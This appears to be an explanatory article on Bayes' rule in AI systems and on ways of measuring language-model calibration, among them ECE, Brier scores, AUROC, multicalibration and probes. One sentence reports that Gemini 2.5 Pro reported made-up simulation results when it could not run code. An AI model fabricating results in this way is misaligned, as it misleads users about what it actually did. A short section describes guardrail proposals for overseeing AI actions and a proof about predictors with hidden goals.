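# Testing the calibration of AI systems that update beliefs by Bayes' rule

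## Probabilities as beliefs, and how Bayes' rule revises them

Bayes' rule is a formula in probability theory for revising a degree of belief when new evidence arrives. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in the 1760s. Many AI systems now answer questions with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a patient has an infection, and revise those probabilities when they receive more information. Researchers test whether the probabilities are calibrated, which means roughly that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and whether the revisions follow Bayes' rule. Most of the research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

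Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain, on a scale from 0 to 1. One way to give this number a meaning is through betting. With a credence of 0.8, it is acceptable to pay $80 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. Bets also show why credences have to be consistent with each other. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends $105 to get $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. Betting is an imperfect measure of credence, since a person who hates gambling may turn down a good bet, and a language model has no money to stake.

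Most Bayesians accept two norms for credences. Probabilism requires that, at any one time, credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, are not negative and sum to 1. Conditionalization requires an agent that receives evidence to lower its credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, and to multiply its other credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If one surviving possibility was twice as probable as another before the evidence, it is still twice as probable afterwards.

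Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation with three ingredients. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, with "P(H | E)" read as "the probability of H given E", the rule is:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

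The bottom line adds up all the ways in which the evidence could have come about, with H true and with H false.

The term "likelihood" can mislead, because in ordinary English it suggests the probability of the hypothesis, while in Bayes' rule it means the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) shows how much the two can differ. About 8% of Americans aged 75 or over at the start of 2000 died that year, but 57% of all the Americans who died that year were 75 or over. Mistaking the second figure for the first overstates an old person's risk of dying about sevenfold.

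The same rule is often easier to use with odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability of its negation:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does. The evidence affects the update only through this ratio.

### A worked example

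Suppose that 30% of the people who come to a clinic have a certain condition. The clinic's test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 20% of those who do not. Among 1,000 visitors the results would on average look like this:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No condition | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

A positive result rules out the 620 people in the negative column. Of the 380 who remain, 240 have the condition, so the posterior is 240/380, or 0.63. After a negative result, 60 of the 620 people have the condition, so the posterior is 0.10. The same update in odds multiplies the prior odds, 3 to 7, by the likelihood ratio of the result. A positive result has a ratio of 0.80/0.20 = 4, which gives odds of 12 to 7, or a probability of 0.63. A negative result has a ratio of 0.20/0.80 = 1/4, which gives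 odds of 3 to 28, or 0.10.

Evidence often arrives in pieces, and each posterior then becomes the prior for the next update. A second positive result multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 48 to 7, and the probability rises to 0.87. If the second result is negative, the odds return to 3 to 7 and the probability to 0.30. These calculations hold only if the two tests err independently. If the laboratory runs the same contaminated sample twice, the second positive adds almost no information, and 0.87 is far too high.

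The answer also depends on the prior. With a base rate of 1% instead of 30%, the same positive test gives a probability of only 0.04. A clinic with good records knows its base rate, but for many questions no such figure exists, and Bayesians disagree about which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add requirements, such as spreading credence evenly when there is no reason to do otherwise. An AI system's posterior can therefore be judged correct only relative to a prior. To test whether language models can carry out Bayesian inference, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) fixed the prior in *From Prompts to Posteriors* for this reason before comparing any model's answer with the correct one.

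### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its neural network, a very large set of numerical weights arranged in layers, takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The test came back", the token "positive" might get 0.5 and "negative" 0.4, with thousands of other tokens sharing the remaining 0.1. A program picks one token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

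The weights come from training. The model receives the first words of a text, usually taken from the internet, and predicts the next one (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2026). After each example, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct word more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples that developers choose or write to teach a particular skill, such as texts with correct sums to improve arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on simulated conversations in which a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly tried to guess a customer's flight preferences. Afterwards, the models made the same recommendation as the program around 80% of the time.

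Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these "reasoning systems" and notes particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. When applying Bayes' rule, a model in this mode can write down 0.24 and 0.14, add them, and divide 0.24 by the sum before answering "63%", whereas without the mode it has to produce that figure straight after the question.

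In both cases the model generates the "63%" as text, token by token. The network may assign a token probability of 0.95 to writing "63", but this 0.95 is not a credence that the patient is ill. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that token probabilities and credences can differ in either direction. A model can assign a very high probability to its next word when the answer is still very uncertain, or spread its token probabilities over many wordings of an answer that is hardly in doubt.

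### Three kinds of system

Researchers have tested quite different systems under the name of Bayesian AI. The most familiar is a general language model that states probabilities when asked. Any skill it has at updating them is a by-product of training on text. Filbry and colleagues gave five such models a prompt describing an invented world of protein classes, including the prior and all the likelihoods. With reasoning mode off, the models' answers were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. The three models that had a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer when it was on.

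Some networks are trained only to output posteriors. In the clinic example, a programmer would simulate patients, giving each one the condition with probability 0.3 and then drawing a test result. The network receives only the result and outputs a probability that the patient has the condition. The less probability it gave to the patient's true state, the more heavily training penalises it. Under a suitable penalty, such as the negative logarithm of that probability, a network has the lowest average penalty over many patients if it outputs 0.63 after a positive test and 0.10 after a negative one, so nobody has to program Bayes' rule into it. Because the programmer wrote the simulation, the right answer is available for every case, which makes these networks the best controlled subjects in the field. Filbry and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which transformers, the network design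 behind most language models, learned to approximate Bayesian inference in this way. Such results are only weak evidence of how a general model handles a question in plain English.

The third kind is a language model that writes and runs code for Bayes' rule. Running code matters most where the posterior has no simple formula. In a harder version of the protein world, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

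A model that uses code to apply Bayes' rule avoids arithmetic mistakes but can still set up the problem incorrectly. Suppose it misreads the clinic's figures and enters 80% as the rate of positive tests among healthy people. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a correct program reports that a positive test leaves the probability at 30%. Testing such a system mostly means checking the prior and likelihoods entered into the program.

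Some systems do not fit neatly into one of these kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro changes from one kind to another when a user turns on code execution, and the fine-tuned models of Qiu and colleagues are general language models with some of the training of a purpose-built network. A result therefore applies to a model with particular settings and tools, and may not hold when these change.

### Why the test matters

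The standard example comes from medicine, where physicians routinely screen for diseases of known prevalence with tests of known accuracy. A common mistake is to report a test's detection rate, say 80%, as the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill. If a clinic treats patients whose probability of illness is above 70%, an AI assistant that makes this mistake would recommend treating a patient whose actual probability is 63%.

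In scientific research the errors compound, because an automated researcher uses its current credences to choose the experiment from which it expects to learn most. One bad update therefore also worsens the choice of the next experiment. Filbry and colleagues measured the effect in the simpler protein world and in a game of twenty questions about animals. Models without reasoning mode ended up giving the true hypothesis a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did.

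Some proposals for making advanced AI safe also depend on trustworthy probabilities. One is Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose using it as a guardrail on other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the estimate crossed a threshold. They argue that the system should be Bayesian to avoid overconfidence. Suppose that two explanations fit the data equally well, and that an action is harmful according to one and harmless according to the other. Ordinary training may settle on either explanation, and a system that settled on the harmless one would allow the action. A Bayesian system would average over both and report a probability of harm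 near one half. The design also separates the probability of an event from the probability of the words that describe it, which an ordinary language model conflates.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define an honest predictor as one that is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", and train it to approximate the Bayesian posterior. Their guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and in effect limits the factor by which release may multiply the odds of harm. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous through hidden goals. The proof measures danger against the posterior, not against what actually happens, and it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper only lists requirements for one component,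 which separates people's claims from established facts. How closely a real network would approximate the posterior therefore still has to be measured.

Papamarkou and colleagues doubt that making language models themselves Bayesian is currently practical, and propose making the software that directs them Bayesian instead. In one of their examples, a controller keeps a credence that a piece of code will pass its tests. It treats each message from a language model or checking tool as evidence, like a test result in the clinic, and asks for another opinion only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. It also discounts unreliable sources by raising their likelihoods to a power. With an exponent of one half, a likelihood ratio of 4 shrinks to 2, and the clinic's 30% would rise to 46% instead of 63%.

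This is a position paper on decision-making and offers no proof of safety. It concedes that simple prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks. The models still need testing under this scheme, because their stated chances of success tend to be too high and the controller has to correct them against actual outcomes. When one model is asked the same question several times, its answers share errors, so the controller may count the same evidence more than once.

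All of these uses raise three questions, and a system that does well on one may do badly on the others. The first is whether the probabilities match outcomes, which takes a record of many predictions and their results to check. The second is whether the changes follow Bayes' rule. A system that starts from 30% and moves to 63% after a positive test has updated correctly, even if the true base rate is 10% and only 31% of the people with positive tests are ill. The third is whether the system computes its posteriors or has learned to produce numbers that look like them. A language model may answer 63% because it has worked through the clinic's figures or because it has seen a similar exercise in its training data, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

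## Calibration and the statistics that measure it

To check whether a system's probabilities match outcomes, researchers collect many of its answers, record the confidence it gave to each one, and mark each answer right or wrong. The system is calibrated if, for every confidence level c that it uses,

Pr(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for the confidence that language models state in words. For forecasts, "the event happens" replaces "answer is correct". Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer. A model that is wrong after stating 80% confidence may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in five of its answers at that level should be wrong.

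The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram, which plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, because accuracy falls short of confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Few answers may share exactly the same confidence, so researchers usually sort them into bins, such as 70–80%, and plot one point per bin. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, used ten equal bins and added an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, which shows claims of complete certainty separately.

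Suppose that a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points underconfident |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | none |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points overconfident |
| All | 100 | 66 | 66% | |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

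ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

For this model, ECE is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.07. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, some researchers also report the mean confidence minus the overall accuracy, here 0.69 − 0.66 = 0.03. A positive value means the model is overconfident on balance, but this figure understates the miscalibration because the gaps at 30% and 90% partly cancel.

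### What is wrong with ECE

A system can achieve a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the table gave 66% confidence for every answer, its confidence would equal its accuracy and its ECE would be zero, but that confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence, its ECE fell but it got no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Training had mostly shifted its confidence among a few common values.

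ECE also depends on the bins. A single bin covering the whole scale would give the model in the table an ECE of 0.03 instead of 0.07, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Very narrow bins inflate ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model is always about 80% confident and each answer has its own bin, the gap is about 0.2 for a right answer and 0.8 for a wrong one. ECE is then about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, although the true error is zero.

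With ordinary bin choices, the effect is smaller but still noticeable. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. The model mostly stated confidences such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving one boundary slightly could put a large share of the answers into a different bin.

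Even with sensible bins, chance alone produces a positive ECE. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80%, the number of correct answers will rarely be exactly 80. The standard deviation of the observed accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and its average distance from 80% is about 0.03. With 10 answers in the bin, the average distance is about 0.10, and with 10,000 it is about 0.003. ECE uses the absolute differences, so they do not cancel across bins. A calibrated model may therefore have an ECE of 0.03 on a test of 1,000 answers.

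*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the effect with a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 answers in 15 bins. ECE was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong method for correcting a classifier's confidence. The paper compares three such methods on ten real classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same method as choosing by the paper's best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers, while choosing by a version of ECE that the paper designed to reduce the bias did so for seven.

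### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule grades each answer separately, so it needs no bins. The Brier score is the mean of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Researchers often reverse its sign and call it log loss, so that lower is better for both. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81 under the Brier score and 2.30 in log loss. At 99% the scores are 0.98 and 4.61, and at 100% they are 1 and infinity. Log loss therefore suits settings in which false certainty is disastrous, but a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes a model's average infinite.

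Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true credence. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show in their design for a benchmark of AI forecasters. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

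The forecaster cannot affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Under the distance |p − x|, a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% but only 0.20 for reporting 100%, and so has a reason to exaggerate.

Even a proper score can fail to give forecasters an incentive to report the probabilities they believe if the reward depends only on rank. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in which, near the end, players just behind the leader have an incentive to submit bolder probabilities than they believe. An AI leaderboard on which only first place counts could give developers a similar incentive.

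The two scores can also rank forecasts differently when there are more than two outcomes. In one of MacKay's examples, Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gets the better logarithmic score because they gave the actual result more probability. The first gets a slightly better Brier score, which also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between the other two results. This disagreement cannot occur when there are only two outcomes.

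### What the Brier score is made of

The Brier score measures more than calibration. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way of splitting it into three parts in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. The calibration error is like ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, so it is high when answers are mostly right at some levels and mostly wrong at others.

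The split follows from the algebra used to prove that the Brier score is proper. Within a group of answers that share a confidence p and have accuracy f, the mean Brier score is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term, averaged over all answers, is the calibration error. The second term averages to a(1 − a) minus the resolution, where a is the overall accuracy and the resolution is the variance of f between groups. The split is exact if every answer in a group has the same confidence, and approximate for bins that mix different confidences.

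For the model in the table, uncertainty is 0.2244, calibration error is 0.0070 and resolution is 0.0244, which gives a Brier score of 0.2070. The version that always outputs 66% has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.2244, which is worse than the model's even though its ECE is better.

In a real case of this kind, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with a measure based on consensus among its answers and one read from its internal activity. ECE was 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 respectively, and the differences were within the range of chance. These pooled figures are only roughly comparable because they come from somewhat different sets of questions. But a researcher who looked at ECE alone would have had no reason to prefer any of the three measures, even though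 the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

A Brier score means little without a baseline, because its uncertainty term depends on how often the answer is "yes" or "correct". *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that always forecasting the overall frequency, a, gives a score of a(1 − a). A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

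This complicates comparisons between language models. If models forecast the same events, uncertainty is the same for all of them and does not affect the comparison. If they state confidence in their own answers, uncertainty depends on each model's accuracy. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models mainly by the Brier score and treats a lower score as better calibration, although a model can also lower its score by answering more questions correctly. The paper provides a useful baseline of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the expected score for random guesses on four-option questions, each with a confidence of 25%.

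### Discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes as the probability that a correct answer receives a higher confidence score than an incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

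The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers a user would accept against the share of wrong answers they would accept, for every possible confidence threshold. In the table, a user who accepts only answers with at least 90% confidence keeps 40 of the 66 correct answers (61%) and 10 of the 34 wrong ones (29%). Lowering the threshold to 60% raises these shares to 88% and 65%.

The area can also be computed by counting pairs. There are 66 × 34 = 2,244 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,176 pairs, and the two are tied in 712. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,176 + 356) / 2,244, or 0.68.

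AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving them all, to 15%, 30% and 45%, would leave the model's AUROC at 0.68 but make it severely underconfident. Always answering 66% gives perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that strong discrimination neither requires nor implies good calibration. A user who wants to send the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers to a human reviewer mainly needs discrimination, while a clinic that treats patients whose predicted chance of illness is above 70% also needs calibration.

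### Better estimates of calibration error

Even without bins, a small change in a model's probabilities can greatly change its ECE. Suppose a model gives 50.1% to 1,000 statements that are all false and 49.9% to 1,000 statements that are all true. Its ECE, computed separately at the two values, is 0.501, but if it rounded both to 50%, its ECE would be zero. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) cites a general proof that a predictor can be arbitrarily close to a calibrated one and still have an ECE near one half.

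*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) explains that if confidence can take any value within some range, no estimator of expected calibration error (ECE) is accurate for every possible pattern of outcomes, however many answers there are. Each exact confidence value may occur only once, and a single outcome can't show how often answers with that confidence are correct. Any estimate therefore has to assume that answers with similar confidence have similar accuracy.

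A common remedy is to smooth the data instead of cutting it into bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, average over nearby answers with weights that fall off gradually, so that no answer changes groups at a boundary. The method produces a reliability diagram and an error value. The smoothing width still matters, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixed it at 0.05 to keep its results comparable with earlier work that used bins.

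Chatterjee and Barber propose an alternative that needs no bins or smoothing width. They sort the answers by confidence, subtract the confidence from each outcome, and multiply the results for each pair of neighbours. With two neighbours at 80%, the product is 0.04 if both are right, −0.16 if one is right and 0.64 if both are wrong. If the model is calibrated, these cases have probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, so the average product is zero. If its true accuracy at that level is 60%, the average is 0.04, the square of the 0.20 gap. The method estimates the squared version of ECE and does not overestimate it on average. It also provides a formal test of whether a system is perfectly calibrated. The basic version assumes that no two confidences are equal, so researchers need the extended version, which handles ties, for language models that repeat a few round numbers.

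Another approach is to test whether a correction would help. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a correction, such as "read 90% as 80%", on some of the answers and measures how much it improves the score on others. A correction that only fits noise will fail on the new answers, so chance does not inflate the average estimate as it does with ECE. However, the method tends to underestimate the error. In tests on two-outcome problems where the true error was known, its typical estimate was 84% of the true value. Most methods that fit and measured on the same answers overestimated the error in 69–98% of the simulated test sets, compared with 13–34% for versions of V-ECE.

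These results do not rule out bins. ECE with equally full bins was statistically tied with the standard version of V-ECE on the two-outcome problems, and Roelofs and colleagues also found equally full bins less biased than equally wide ones. The V-ECE tests used classifiers for tabular data, not language models. A language model that gives only 80, 90, 95 or 100 as its confidence hardly needs bins, since researchers can compute its accuracy at each value. The main remaining problem is then chance, and a confidence interval around the calibration error shows how large its effect could be.

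A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are safe to act on. The model that assigns 50.1% to false statements and 49.9% to true ones would be calibrated if it rounded both to 50%, but anyone who acts on every statement it rates above 50% will be wrong each time. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that ECE offers guarantees for decisions but is often impossible to estimate, while the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor can be estimated but offers no such guarantees.

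Their compromise, the cutoff calibration error, uses ranges of confidence, such as everything above 70%. It adds up the signed gaps in each range, divides by the total number of answers, and takes the largest result in either direction. In the table this is 0.05, from the overconfident answers at 90%. According to *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026), the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, but the guarantee covers a narrower set of ways a user might reinterpret the probabilities than a full guarantee would.

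### How many questions a test needs

A test needs roughly 256 answers given at 80% confidence to measure their accuracy to within 5 percentage points (about two standard errors), and 1,600 to measure it to within 2 points. High confidence is harder to check because errors are rare. A calibrated model should average one error per 100 answers given at 99% confidence, but a model whose true accuracy on such answers is 97% will also make at most one error in 100 about a fifth of the time.

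Comparing two models on the same questions is easier than measuring each separately, since both face the same lucky and unlucky outcomes. MacKay shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the difference between their Brier scores over N independent questions is less than δ/√N. With 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1, this bound is 0.01, so the scores should differ by more than 0.02 before one forecaster is judged better. MacKay won a tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, and attributes the win to luck.

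A researcher planning a test should also allow for the chance of missing a real difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions give an 80% chance of detecting an advantage, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They assume that the two sets of probabilities typically differ by 0.15 and that outcomes are close to even:

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
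| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. With a typical disagreement of 0.1, as in MacKay's example, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take only about 155 questions. In a simulation with 350 questions, three artificial forecasters that had information the market lacked beat it by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

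Actual studies face the same limits. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether language models forecast better after seeing each other's reasoning, using 202 questions from a forecasting tournament. The smallest change in log loss it had an 80% chance of detecting ranged from 0.023 to 0.061, depending on the set-up. The four changes it observed were smaller, between 0.008 and 0.022 in size, and only one was statistically significant. All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election provide less evidence than ten on unrelated subjects, because one surprise can decide them all.

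### Calibration within subgroups

A system can be calibrated for a population as a whole but wrong about every group within it. Suppose that a third of the clinic's visitors smoke, and that the condition affects 50% of smokers and 20% of everyone else. The overall rate is 30%, so a program that gives every visitor a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, even though its figure is 20 points too low for smokers and 10 points too high for everyone else.

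The reliability diagram cannot show this, because it sorts people only by the probability they received. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a chosen list. The groups may overlap, so one person can count both as a smoker and as someone over 60. A program can achieve multicalibration by repeatedly finding the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error and resetting the probability there to the observed frequency.

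Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a program that estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct. After they had corrected its estimates for each topic, they still found overestimates and underestimates that nearly cancelled out. For answers about computer security with estimates of 70–80%, the mean estimate was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the language model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the remaining answers, although the mean estimate was about 76% in both groups. Correcting the estimates for groups based on the reasoning, as well as for topics, lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% on four sets of questions, while the average calibration error across topics stayed about the same.

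Such groups are useful only if someone thinks of them. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that searches for them automatically. It arranges questions so that those with similar calibration errors lie close together, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. In an artificial test with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method recovered the hidden pattern with a correlation of 0.95. When applied to twelve language models and four benchmarks, it found in many cases that calibration errors varied between groups of questions, though some models had much the same bias throughout a benchmark.

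Searching through many groups also increases the risk of finding errors that are not there. If researchers divide 2,000 answers among ten topics and ten confidence levels, each combination contains 20 answers on average. At 80% confidence, chance alone produces a typical gap of about 0.07, and some of the hundred combinations will look much worse. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore penalise neighbourhoods with too few questions and check the patterns on answers they did not use in the search.

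## Which number counts as a model's belief

Every calibration statistic starts from a list of probabilities. For a weather service these are the published forecasts, but a language model can yield several probabilities for the same claim. Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and answers "yes" when asked whether the patient has the clinic's condition. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is, look up the token probability of "yes", repeat the question many times and count the answers, estimate its confidence from the network's internal activity, or infer it from whether the model recommends treatment. If the model states 95% confidence but the token probability is 70%, it may be overconfident by one measure and well calibrated by the other.

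| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a probability | Text output |
| Token probability | Compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" | Output probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | Repeat the question and count the answers | Text output from many runs |
| Probe reading | Train a simple statistical model on the network's activity | Internal activity and labelled examples |
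| Credence implied by choices | Offer decisions that depend on the probability | Text output and assumptions about preferences |

### How to obtain each number

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to obtain and the only one that most users see. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, point out that a single report depends partly on chance, because the model picks tokens at random. A model may state 75% on one run and 85% on the next. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), a model's repeated judgements of the same event vary most when their average is near the middle of the scale, as people's do. Averaging many reports reduces this noise but can't remove a habit, acquired in training, of stating high numbers.

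Many companies do not give users access to token probabilities. Keeling and Street show that even with access, it is hard to turn the probabilities of words into a credence in a claim. Suppose a model, asked whether a patient has a condition, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, other affirmative words such as "absolutely" 0.10, "No" and its equivalents 0.20, "probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. Taking "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.50, and adding its equivalents gives 0.60. Dividing by the total for all affirmative and negative words gives 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. But this ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of "probably" with a 60% chance of "yes". Rewording the question can also change all these figures, even when the claim is the same.

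Counting repeated answers doesn't require token probabilities, but the result depends on the user's settings. The most important is temperature, which sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the program draws from them. If a model gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, about 70% of its answers will be "yes". At a temperature of 0.5 the share rises to 84%, and at 2 it falls to 60%, although the model's weights haven't changed. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 as the least arbitrary choice because it usually matches training. Even then, they see no established reason for the share of answers to equal a credence. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time.

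A probe needs access to the network's internal activity, which usually means a model whose weights are public. Researchers show the model many true and false sentences, record its activity, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. But the probe may pick up something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss probes from an earlier study that classified over 80% of common facts correctly. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. Among settled facts, truth also coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats its probes' probabilities as estimates of how strongly the network's activity supports a claim, not as direct observations of a credence.

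Herrmann and Levinstein reject both bets and payment under a proper scoring rule as ways to find a language model's credences, because a model can't receive money. Researchers can still give it decisions to make, but its choices depend on its preferences as well as its credences. For example, a model that recommends treatment may have a credence of 80% and a treatment threshold of 70%, or a credence of 40% and a threshold of 30%.

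### Evidence that the numbers differ

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several measures of confidence in one small model, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance. The spread of its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on where in the network they were applied.

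Ten repeated samples scored 0.999, but Cacioli got this score by counting how many samples matched the correct answer, which requires an answer key. On a separate set of 2,000 questions, the samples were all right or all wrong in 84.6% of cases, so the count almost revealed whether an answer was correct. Agreement among samples alone doesn't show whether a model is consistently right or repeating the same mistake.

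Small models may be bad at putting a number on their confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside three families of models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, based on its internal activity when it was asked only for an answer. They trained another to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80, so the model's internal activity held a good deal of information about which questions it would get right.

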